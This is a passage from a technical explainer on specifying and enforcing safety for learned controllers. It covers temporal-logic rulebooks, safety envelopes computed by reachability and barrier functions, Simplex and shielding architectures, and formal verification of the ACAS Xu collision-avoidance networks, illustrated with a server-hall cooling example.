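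*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) developed such an ordering for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. In a rulebook, each rule has a priority and a measure of how badly a run violates it. A lower-priority rule is used only to compare runs that do equally well on the rules above it. Suppose one run in the heatwave peaks at 31.5 °C with nine compressor starts an hour, and another peaks at 32.5 °C with six. If the temperature limit ranks first, the first run is better. If the designers had instead added up the excesses, the second run would have ranked higher, because it exceeds the temperature limit by 0.5 °C while the first exceeds the limit on starts by 3.

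Ranking the rules means the designers don't have to say how many compressor starts one degree is worth. But the slightest violation of a higher rule then outweighs any violation of a lower one. One minute at 32.01 °C would count as worse than wrecking the compressor, unless the designers build some tolerance into the temperature rule. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, but then for some pairs of runs neither is better, and the controller must still act.

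Other conflicts are in the formulas themselves, and software can in principle find them before anyone builds the plant. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) calls doing this efficiently for a set of STL requirements an important open problem. Even a fast check can miss a conflict if it only tests whether some run satisfies every requirement. "Whenever there is smoke, the fans are off" and "whenever the air is above 27 °C, the fans run" pass that test, since a run with no smoke and no heat satisfies both. They conflict only when the hall is hot and smoky at the same time, so the engineers have to check whether any run that includes that situation can satisfy both.

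### Completing a partial specification and learning one from records

Engineers often know which outcome they must avoid but not what the controller should do in each situation. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* proposes starting from a partial specification, which fixes a safety condition such as "never collide" but leaves gaps elsewhere. It may list situations without the right action, or actions without the situations in which they are safe. Software can fill some gaps by analysing the trained network. It might find that the network sets the fans to at least 80% whenever the air is above 29 °C. Calculating which actions are safe can fill other gaps.

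A rule extracted from the network describes what the network does, which may be wrong, so Mitsch proposes testing the completed specification against a model of the plant with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If fans at 80% cannot keep the air below 32 °C, the proof fails, and the engineers can use the counterexample to retrain the network. The same model can also supply a reward that falls as soon as an action makes later harm unavoidable. Mitsch only sketches the framework and reports no experiments with it. People still have to supply the safety condition, because a specification taken entirely from the network would allow whatever the network does.

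Specification mining infers formulas from recorded runs. In its simplest form, the engineer supplies a template such as "always at most c" and software finds the lowest c that fits the records. If the highest temperature recorded under the hall's old thermostat was 24.8 °C, the result is "always at most 24.8". This formula describes how the old thermostat ran the hall, and it would forbid an energy-saving controller from running the hall at a harmless 26.5 °C. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* warns of this problem with formulas learned from demonstrations, and has the teacher also judge the robot's own attempts.

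People can judge attempts at a task that no person can do. An operator who could never set fan speeds every minute may still recognise that an afternoon's run was unacceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents software that reduces the number of judgements required. The software lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit the runs labelled so far. It then constructs a run that satisfies one of these formulas and violates another, and asks the teacher whether that run is acceptable. The answer eliminates at least one formula and often many.

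Across 36 target formulas, the software always found the right one when it compared all the candidates, of which there were up to 5.1 million. After ten initial examples, it needed on average 6.2 more answers from the teacher, or 2.5 where the runs had to be physically possible in a given environment. However, the teacher was a program that never made a mistake. If a person mislabelled one run, the software would eliminate the right formula, and the method has no step for restoring it. The formulas also lack time bounds, so they could express "the air returns to 27 °C" but not "the air returns to 27 °C within 30 minutes".

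### Common errors

The formula "whenever the air exceeds 33 °C, the fans run at full speed" holds for the five readings above with a margin of 2, because the hottest reading is 2 °C below 33. It would hold with the same margin if the fans had no power. Any formula of the form "whenever A, then B" is true of a run in which A never happens, which logicians call vacuous truth. Engineers can detect this problem by counting how often A occurred in the trials. If A never occurred, they have to run trials that bring it about.

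Wrong deadlines often come from miscounting readings. A 30-minute interval contains four readings taken ten minutes apart, counting both ends, so a programmer who checks only three has written the 20-minute rule by mistake. The five readings would then fail a requirement that they meet. Two artificial runs will expose the error. One recovers exactly at the deadline and should pass, and the other recovers one reading later and should fail.

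An average can hide the event that the requirement was supposed to prevent. Readings of 20, 20, 40, 20 and 20 °C have a mean of 24 °C, so they satisfy "on average at most 27" even though the 40 °C peak shuts down the servers. Engineers can find such cases by checking the worst moment in each run that passed. When damage builds up slowly, however, a limit on every moment may forbid short peaks that do no harm.

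A controller may also comply without doing anything useful. Full cooling all year would satisfy both temperature formulas, and a delivery drone that never takes off will never hit anyone. A specification that forbids bad outcomes therefore also needs to require good ones, such as "eventually[0,20] the parcel is at its destination", or limit energy use. Running the formulas on an obviously useless controller can reveal the problem, because if it passes, a requirement is missing. Even with that requirement added, the controller may cause harm that no formula covers.

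Engineers increasingly use language models to translate requirements from English into STL, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau* cautions that people must check the result closely. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that can help, STL Debugger, which produces example runs for a formula so that its author can see whether it means what they intended. The people who wrote that paper's formulas found that they needed the tool even though they had a background in logic.

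### Whether people can tell if a formula is right

Supporters of formal specifications often argue that people can read them, unlike the weights of a neural network. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this kind of interpretability for temporal logic. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

They then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 cases drawn at random from 60. Each case showed a capture-the-flag game on a grid, with stationary opponents, and an STL formula that restricted the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether the formula was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win the game), whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Depending on the case, the formula appeared in its raw form, as an indented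 English translation or as a decision tree.

On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, but always answering "valid" would score about 50%, because half of the 60 formulas were valid. Participants leaned towards "valid", which is the worst direction to err in for safety. When a formula allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right, perhaps because they stopped looking after finding one winning plan.

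Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but participants who had it were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Although participants preferred the English version, the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the errors. The game was new to everyone, so an engineer who knows the plant might do better, but the formulas were short compared with what a real robot would need.

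Siu and four new colleagues then tested whether working through examples would help. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), 55 people each judged ten cases with two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Some had to draw example runs before answering, and some of these also learned from the software whether their runs satisfied the formula. Accuracy was 62% without drawing, 66% with drawing and 67% with drawing and feedback. These differences were not significant, and the people who drew took about twice as long. Among those who drew without feedback, 34% of the runs violated the formula, sometimes because people had miscounted a deadline by one step.

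People do better when the software supplies the examples. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic wrote queries about an agent's behaviour in a temporal logic, watched video clips that matched, and understood the results. Their task was easier because finding one run that matches a formula takes less work than judging every run the formula allows. Still, the result supports a suggestion by Hurley and colleagues that software should show people runs that only just satisfy a formula.

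In the server hall, such a run might be a day on which the air climbs to 31 °C, drops to 27 °C for a moment every half hour and climbs again. This run satisfies both formulas, and one such day fits within the annual 1% allowance. An engineer who had approved the formulas would see from the graph that the servers were hot for most of the day, and could then change the end of the second formula to "eventually[0,30] always[0,10] (T ≤ 27)". The air would then have to return to 27 °C or below within half an hour and stay there for ten minutes.

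## Computing a safety envelope and enforcing it during operation

Checking a formula against a recorded run can show that the air passed 32 °C, but only after the servers have shut down. To prevent the violation, a monitor has to intervene while the plant is still inside its safety envelope, so engineers compute the envelope in advance.

### States that are still recoverable

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains the states that satisfy the limits now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the system will go on satisfying them. The paper gives the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit the wall yet, but it is outside the safe set because it would need about 125 metres to stop, even with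 hard braking at 8 m/s².

The definition of a safe set uses invariance. A set S is forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts in S never leaves it:

x(t₀) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀.

A safe set is a forward invariant set that lies within the limits. Invariance depends on the controller, since a driver who brakes late needs more room than one who brakes early. The viability kernel is the largest set within the limits that any controller could make invariant, given what the actuators can do. Most envelopes in use are smaller, because engineers can include only the states from which their own backup controller recovers.

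In the server hall, the backup cooling needs four minutes to stop the rise. Let τ be the number of minutes it still needs, so that τ is 4 while the backup is off and counts down to 0 once it starts. The hall is recoverable if

T + 0.5τ ≤ 32.

While the backup is starting, T rises by at most 0.5 °C and τ falls by 1 each minute, so the left-hand side cannot increase. With the backup off, the condition becomes T ≤ 30. The set is therefore invariant as long as the monitor starts the backup before the air passes 30 °C. A state with the air at 31 °C is in the set if and only if the backup started at least two minutes ago.

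The monitor has only a reading to go on, once a minute, and the reading may be 0.5 °C too low. Each of these delays and errors lowers the reading at which it has to act:

| Contribution | °C |
|---|---|
| Strict limit on the air temperature | 32.0 |
| Rise while the backup takes effect (4 minutes at 0.5 °C) | −2.0 |
| Rise between two checks (1 minute at 0.5 °C) | −0.5 |
| Largest sensor error | −0.5 |
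| Reading at which the monitor starts the backup | 29.0 |

Suppose the cooling fails just after a check at which the reading was 28.9 °C and the air was at 29.4 °C. A minute later the air is at 29.9 °C, the reading is at least 29.4 °C, and the monitor starts the backup. The air peaks at 31.9 °C four minutes later. A monitor that started the backup only at a reading of 32 °C could let the air reach 35 °C.

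Engineers can retrain or replace the neural network without changing the switching point, as long as the hall and its backup still behave as the calculation assumes.

### Reachability as a worst-case game

The hall can be solved with one line of algebra. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a general method for plants with several interacting quantities, and treats the problem as a game between the controller and an opponent. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. One player steers the first aircraft to avoid a conflict, while the other steers the second aircraft to cause one. If the first player can keep the aircraft five miles apart against the best possible opponent, the starting state is safe whatever the second aircraft does. In other plants, the opponent represents wind, a sudden load or anything else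 the controller can't command.

The computation has four steps:

1. Engineers choose a margin ℓ(x) that is positive in acceptable states x and negative in unacceptable ones. For the hall, ℓ is 32 − T.
2. They write a model of the next state, x′ = f(x, u, d), where u is the control action and d the disturbance, and they set bounds on both.
3. They lay a grid over all the states and give each point the starting value V₀(x) = ℓ(x).
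4. They work backwards in time, giving each point the new value

   Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of Vₖ(f(x, u, d)) }.

The inner minimum selects the worst disturbance, and the maximum selects the best action against it. Comparing the result with ℓ(x) accounts for the margin in the present state. After k iterations, V(x) is the largest margin that any controller can guarantee over the next k steps. For the hall, this is the best guaranteed robustness margin of the formula "always (T ≤ 32)".

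The envelope consists of the states where V is zero or more. With the backup off and the air at 29 °C, ℓ is 3 but V is 1, because the air can warm by another 2 °C even if the backup starts at once. At 31 °C, ℓ is still 1 and V is −1, so no action can prevent a violation in the worst case. The computation also yields a backup controller, which takes the action that achieved the maximum in each state.

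For plants that change continuously, the last step becomes a partial differential equation, a form of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d), ℓ(x) − V } = 0.

The function f gives the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V · f is the resulting rate of change in V. The guarantee covers only the period for which the engineers computed V, unless they continue the computation until the values stop changing.

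The method handles complicated dynamics and envelopes of any shape, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. A drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation make twelve variables, which need 10²⁴ points. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some systems into smaller ones and solve them separately. Nine years later, *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still gives exponential growth as the reason the classical method works only for systems with few variables. Other methods, such as the one in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026), train a neural network to approximate V without a grid. This makes larger problems feasible, but engineers have to check the learned envelope before they can rely on it.

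### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Control barrier functions avoid the grid. Engineers propose a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the states they want to stay in, and then check a condition on its rate of change. As *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets it out for systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u, every state must offer an action u for which

∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x).

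The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number. The condition allows the margin h to shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small. If h shrinks as fast as the condition allows, it equals h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

A safety filter uses the condition to correct the learned controller. At every moment it solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, to find the action closest to the requested one that still satisfies the inequality. Suppose the hall had cooling that acted at once, with dT/dt = 0.5 − u for a cooling level u between 0 and 1. With h = 32 − T and α = 0.1 per minute, the condition becomes u ≥ 0.5 − 0.1(32 − T). If the learned controller keeps asking for a cooling level of 0.1, the filter responds as follows:

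| Air temperature, °C | Lowest level allowed | Level after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 29 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 31 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The filter's correction grows gradually, whereas the hall's monitor switches from no intervention to full backup at 29 °C. A larger α would make the filter act later and more sharply.

The difficulty is finding a valid h. In the example, a cooling system that could only reach level 0.4 would have no permitted action above 31 °C, so 32 − T would not be a barrier function for that hall. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this conflict between safety and actuator limits. For plants with linear equations, it derives tests that show in advance where the filter will always find an action. For other plants, engineers often have to guess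 h and test it. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines barrier functions with reachability, which supplies a suitable h but again requires heavy computation.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances, the system is guaranteed to stay only within an enlarged version of the set. In the example, if equipment missing from the model adds 0.05 °C a minute, h can fall to −0.05/0.1 = −0.5, and the air can reach 32.5 °C. To keep the air below 32 °C, the engineers would have to design for a limit of 31.5 °C.

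### A safe distance between cars

For cars in a single lane, the worst case can be solved by hand. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by Mobileye, gives a formula for the smallest safe gap behind another car. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at a rate B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may still be accelerating at a rate a during that time, and then brakes at a rate b.

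During the response, the rear car covers vᵣρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of vᵣ + aρ. It needs another (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b to stop, while the front car stops within v_f²/2B. The gap must make up the difference:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if the result is negative. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) treats this distance as an envelope. While the gap is large enough, the car may accelerate or brake at any rate that it is capable of. Otherwise it must carry out a prescribed manoeuvre, the "proper response", which in this case means braking at b.

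The distance depends heavily on the values that engineers put in. The table uses made-up but plausible ones for two cars travelling at 60 km/h:

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s², B = 8 m/s² | 33 m |
| The same, but the response takes 1 s | 49 m |
| The same, but the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 19 m |
| The same, but the front car brakes at 6 m/s² | 27 m |

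Most of these values depend on people. B depends on how hard the driver ahead is likely to brake. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), b is the hardest braking that is still comfortable, which depends on the passengers. For an automated car, ρ depends on the machine, but the person driving behind it has a response time too. If that person needs 1.15 seconds, like the careful driver in UN Regulation 157, the first row's other values give a safe distance of 54 metres, compared with 33 metres under the two-second rule taught to learner drivers.

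The proof that RSS prevents collisions also requires all other road users to meet certain constraints (*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, 2024). *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) accordingly describes the aim as ensuring that a car does not cause an accident, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in one. RSS needs no record of how a good driver performs the whole task, but it does need assumptions about how people brake and react. In the server hall, engineers can measure the corresponding values for pumps and air.

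### Switching, shielding and filtering

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the plant and a simple, well-understood one takes over when the plant nears the edge of the envelope. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The server hall's monitor and backup follow the same pattern. Simplex remains in use, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

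If nobody can write the envelope as a formula, the monitor can instead simulate, many times a second, what would happen if the backup took over now. The complex controller may continue as long as the predicted path stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of states that pass this check an implicit safe set.

A shield blocks individual unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields from a temporal-logic specification and a simplified model of the environment, again by solving a game against the worst case. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. It also works during training, so the policy can explore without the accidents that trial and error would otherwise cause.

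Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, obtain the list of safe actions from a computer-checked proof about the plant. A separate monitor checks whether the plant still moves as the model's equations predict. While the predictions hold, the policy may take only actions proven safe. If they fail, the proof no longer applies, and the policy may try any action that might bring the plant back to conditions the model covers. In their early experiments with a simulated cruise control, restricting the policy also helped it find safe behaviour sooner.

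A shield can enforce a rule such as "always at most 32 °C" because there is a last moment when an action can still prevent a violation. It cannot enforce a rule with no deadline, such as "eventually the filter is clean", because no single action ever breaks it. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) describes this as a fundamental limit of shields and proposes software that recommends actions without imposing them.

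In aviation, the standard ASTM F3269 describes how to build such an arrangement. The first edition, from 2017, covered drones, and the 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. The arrangement surrounds the "complex function", which may be a neural network, with a component that checks its inputs, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers must assure these surrounding parts to the level required for the hazard, while the complex function itself may meet a lower level. This could matter a great deal for learned controllers, because developers have so far fitted machine learning into conventional assurance only up to level C. Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers still need some confidence in the main controller.

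### Results on aircraft and vehicles

The best-known success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. It continually predicts the path of an automatic recovery, a roll to wings level followed by a hard pull-up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The system takes control when the recovery is about to become impossible.

In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. At that rate, it would have covered the remaining height in under nine seconds. The student's instructor was calling over the radio for the third time when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above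 the ground. The F-16's manufacturer has credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

Auto GCAS contains no learned component, and the main controller it monitors is a human pilot. Its record shows that a monitor with a last-moment recovery can work in service without a model of what the main controller will do. But its recovery manoeuvre is unusually simple, and an aircraft is usually safer after climbing, whereas a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind.

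A project with an off-road vehicle shows how hard it can be to transfer a proven envelope to real hardware. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover to find states from which the vehicle can always reach its next waypoint within a specified error. They proved that in every such state, some action keeps the vehicle within this set of states until it arrives. The proof took several months. They then used software to turn it into a monitor that can check the network's actions with negligible computation.

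The researchers' first definition of a safe state was so strict that too many of the waypoints from the vehicle's route planner counted as unsafe, so they relaxed it and redid the proof. In a simple simulation, an early network reached over 99% of feasible waypoints, and the safety net worked. But the real vehicle responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one. The researchers retrained the network in a more realistic simulator, and testers found that it followed the planned path more closely than the old controller. The proof still assumed instant steering, however, so the safety net could not yet be used on the real vehicle.

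Antonakis and Kraïem report in *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection* that aircraft manufacturers still set most flight limits by hand. Engineers analyse test data, choose limits on quantities such as the angle of the wing to the airflow, and tune the software that enforces them. Researchers have also trained protection software by reinforcement learning, but Antonakis and Kraïem say the lack of theoretical guarantees is blocking its industrial use. They cite a barrier-function filter that does offer a guarantee, although its designer demonstrated it only on a simulated missile.

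### How the protection fails

The 29 °C calculation assumes that the backup stops the rise in four minutes. If the learned controller saves energy by letting the chilled-water tank warm up, and the backup draws on the same tank, the backup might need seven minutes and the air could reach 33.5 °C. Testing the backup under the old thermostat, which kept the tank cold, would not reveal this. Engineers would need to add the tank's temperature to the envelope or give the backup its own chilled water. More generally, they have to test the backup in the states that the learned controller puts the plant in.

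Control can also pass repeatedly between the learned controller and the backup. If the monitor returns control as soon as the reading falls below 29 °C, the learned controller may warm the air within a minute and trigger another start. These frequent starts wear out the compressor even though the temperature stays within its limit. Making the backup run for at least ten minutes each time would limit it to six starts an hour. Barrier-function filters can cause similar problems without switching controllers. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how they can bring a system to rest in the wrong place or send it into an endless cycle. A robot whose target lies behind a wall may stop at the wall because the policy keeps commanding it forward and the filter keeps blocking the command.

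An envelope based on the worst case also causes interventions that turn out to be unnecessary. On most days, the air in the server hall would have cooled again from 29 °C without the backup. Starting it needlessly wastes some electricity, but in a vehicle the intervention may itself be dangerous. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions. Frequent false alarms also tempt people to switch the protection off.

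A policy may come to rely on the shield if its reward does not fall when the backup steps in during training, because nothing then discourages it from operating near the edge of the envelope. The calculation for the hall's target of one exceedance in 100 years assumed that the learned controller would need the backup only once in two years. A policy that lets the air drift up to 29 °C every afternoon would need it every day. With a backup that fails one time in 50, the air could then pass 32 °C about every 50 days. Alshiekh and colleagues allow for a penalty whenever the shield corrects an action, which encourages the policy to avoid corrections. Engineers should also count how often the backup starts in service, because the calculation depends on that number.

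Sharing a sensor between the learned controller and the monitor also raises the failure rate. If the sensor sticks at 24 °C once in 20 years on average, the expected rate of exceedances rises from one in 100 years to about one in 17. *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models* (Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues) lists Air France 447, Tuninter 1153 and the Boeing 737 Max 8 among accidents that began with sensor failures. On the 737 Max, an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A separate sensor for the monitor would protect the hall against a stuck reading but would add another source of false alarms.

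### What the protection costs

The monitor prevents the learned controller from using air temperatures between about 29 and 32 °C, even though they are within the strict limit. Better equipment would recover part of that range:

| Change to the hall | Reading at which the backup starts, °C |
|---|---|
| None | 29.0 |
| Sensor error of 0.1 °C instead of 0.5 °C | 29.4 |
| A check every 10 seconds instead of every minute | 29.4 |
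| Backup takes effect in 2 minutes instead of 4 | 30.0 |

For this hall, none of these changes would save much energy. The air may exceed 27 °C for only 1% of the year, so a good controller would rarely come near 29 °C. The protection reduces performance more when the best performance is close to the edge of the safety envelope. For instance, a train that must stop before a signal loses time whenever it brakes earlier than necessary.

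*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this drawback with shields that permit more actions as they gather measurements. A train that brakes at a rate b from speed v needs v²/2b to stop. Suppose its brakes can slow it by 1 m/s², but an unknown downhill slope could cancel up to 0.4 m/s² of that. At 20 m/s, a fixed shield must allow 333 metres for stopping. If measurements show that the slope ahead can cancel at most 0.1 m/s², an adaptive shield can reduce this to 222 metres and let the train brake later.

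Because the measurements are noisy, every new estimate has a small chance of being wrong. The shield starts with a safety budget ε, the total probability of error that the designers accept, and each update uses part of it. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating its estimates. The software also hides the measured values from the policy, which could otherwise select the most favourable ones. Feng and colleagues prove that the system then stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, provided their assumptions about the plant and the noise hold.

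They compared three versions of each policy in simulation. Higher scores are better, but scores from different tasks are not comparable:

| Task | Score without a shield | Score with an adaptive shield | Score with a fixed shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied routes, slope changes fast relative to sensor noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
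| Train on varied routes, slope changes slowly relative to sensor noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

No policy crashed with either kind of shield. Without a shield, policies still crashed after training in four of the five settings, with an average of 25 crashes in the aircraft task. The fixed shield lowered the score in every task and kept the robot from learning to cross the river. The adaptive shield recovered much of the lost score, and nearly all of it in the aircraft task. Shielding increased computing time during training by at most 15%.

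The absence of crashes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated plants satisfied the assumptions in the proofs. On a real railway, someone would still have to supply the steepest possible slope and the fastest rate at which the slope can change. If either value were wrong, the shield could let the train brake too late.

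## Checking a trained network by proof and by searching for failures

A backup controller can keep a plant safe whatever the neural network does, but the failure rate still depends on how often the backup has to take over, and some plants have no suitable backup. Engineers therefore also examine the trained network. They can try to prove that it meets a requirement for every input in some range, or search in simulation for a run that breaks the requirement.

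### Carrying bounds through a network

Many verification tools work on networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. These tools start with a range of inputs and calculate the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, ending with the output.

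Suppose a network with two such units sets the server hall's fan speed y, as a percentage of the maximum, from the temperature reading x:

h₁ = max(0, x − 25)

h₂ = max(0, x − 29)

y = 30 + 10h₁ − 8h₂

The engineers want to prove that the fans run at 45% or more for every reading from 27 to 31 °C.

| Readings, °C | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Bounds on y, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 to 31 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 2 | 34 to 90 |
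| 27 to 29 | 2 to 4 | 0 | 50 to 70 |
| 29 to 31 | 4 to 6 | 0 to 2 | 54 to 90 |

The first attempt fails because its lower bound is only 34%. That bound combines the smallest h₁, which occurs at 27 °C, with the largest h₂, which occurs at 31 °C. No reading produces both, so the software splits the range at 29 °C, where the second unit switches on, and repeats the calculation for each half. Both lower bounds are now above 45%, so the requirement holds for every reading in the range, including those that no test would try.

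Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Between 29 and 31 °C both units are on, and the formula simplifies to y = 2x + 12. Software that tracks this dependence on x gets the exact range of 70 to 74%.

Splitting takes much longer in larger networks. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. Their tool, also called Reluplex, postpones splitting. It searches for an input that breaks the requirement, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets units temporarily have inconsistent values, corrects them one at a time, and splits a unit only after correcting it five times. If no case contains an input that breaks the requirement,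 the requirement holds. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine the state of all the others.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Every second, it advises a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed. Like the rest of ACAS X, ACAS Xu chooses its advisories using a computed table of scores. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 networks to approximate it in less than 3 megabytes.

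There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

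Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks, including the following:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; timed out on 4 | 110 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 | 23 |
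| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |

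The researchers later decided that the 35 violations of the second property were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. These violations came from a flaw in the requirement. The violation of the last property was a real error because the network's output for that input did not match the table. The researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

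They also tested whether an advisory stays the same when every input changes by up to δ. For one starting point, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and four hours with δ = 0.1. The size of the input range can therefore affect proof time as much as the size of the network. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed and monitors the accumulated error, but this does not strictly guarantee that these proofs are correct.

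A more important limitation is that some of the properties cover only a narrow range of situations. The property about an intruder straight ahead applies only when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and both are flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft less than 30 feet sideways in that time, and researchers count anything closer than 500 feet as a near mid-air collision. The proof shows that the network reacts to the intruder, but the reaction comes too late unless the network has already turned the aircraft.

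### From one advisory to a whole encounter

These are all properties of a single decision, which researchers call open-loop properties. A closed-loop property concerns what happens over time, as the network's decisions move the aircraft and the new positions go back into the network. In the server hall, the proof that the fans run at 45% or more is open-loop, so it does not show that 45% is enough to keep the air below 32 °C.

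In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop under favourable assumptions. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A real system must handle much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

The analysis works backwards from all possible near mid-air collisions, which the researchers divided into 1.27 million small sets of states. For each set, their software calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the states in which the network would have given the advisory that led to the collision. It repeated this step until no earlier states remained or it reached an encounter that began beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles). The researchers rounded positions,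 speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, which made the number of inputs finite. The software could then run the network on each grid point without analysing the network's individual units.

The method usually found a collision in less than a minute. The researchers replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. They describe four such encounters:

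| Own speed, ft/s | Intruder's speed, ft/s | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The network turned the aircraft as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, and the network turned it back into it |
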